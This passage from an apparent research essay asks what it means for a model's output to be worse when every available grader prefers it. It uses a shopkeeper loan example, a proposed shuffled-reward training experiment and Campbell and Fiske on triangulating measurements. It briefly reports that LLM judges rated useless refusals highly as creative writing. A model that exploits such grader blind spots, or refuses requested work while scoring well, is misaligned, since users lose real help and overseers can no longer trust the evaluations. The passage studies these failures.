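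A developer could also run a shorter version by training copies of a checkpoint from before the reasoning training, some with correct rewards and others with shuffled ones. Outside researchers could supply the prompts at the last moment and have the outputs graded under code names. The developer would still control the training, so outsiders would have to trust its account of how the two groups' training differed.

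### A flaw that no available grader finds

Suppose a model advises a shopkeeper to take a large loan. The LLM judge and the experts all prefer this advice to an alternative, both before and after rewriting. The advice's sales forecast also proves accurate. If the advice is still worse than the alternative, what could "worse" mean here?

Calling the advice worse might mean that the shop would have been unable to pay its staff if its main supplier had raised prices. The supplier didn't raise them, and none of the graders considered that possibility. The advice was still worse, because it exposed the shopkeeper to a serious risk that the alternative avoided. A grader with more time or better knowledge of the trade could have noticed this, so the claim has a clear meaning even though nobody checked it.

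Suppose no grader could ever find a flaw in the advice, however much time and information they had, and the shopkeeper would have no reason for regret however events turned out. It is hard to say what would then make the advice worse. If its quality didn't depend on any outcome or informed judgment, no evidence could count for or against a claim about that quality, and the shopkeeper would have no reason to care about it.

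A short story has no practical outcomes of this kind, so its quality depends even more on readers. If every available reader prefers a story, calling it worse might mean that they would change their minds after reading more widely or more carefully. If no further reading would change anyone's mind, it is unclear what "worse" would mean.

Campbell and Fiske discuss the physicist Percy Bridgman's 1927 claim that different sets of measuring operations strictly define different concepts. On that view, "good according to the LLM judge" and "good according to experts" are separate concepts, and an output that scores well on both can be worse in some further sense only if another measurement defines that sense. Campbell and Fiske instead treat independent measurements as imperfect attempts to capture the same thing. They compare relying on one method to looking at a distorted room through one eye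 from a fixed point. Rooms of countless different shapes would look the same, and a second viewpoint rules most of them out.

LLM judges rated some refusals highly as creative writing, but the refusals were useless, as anyone who had asked for a story would have said. So when someone calls an output worse even though every available grader approves of it, the claim is best read as a prediction that a better-informed or more careful grader would disagree. The person making it should be able to say what that grader would notice.
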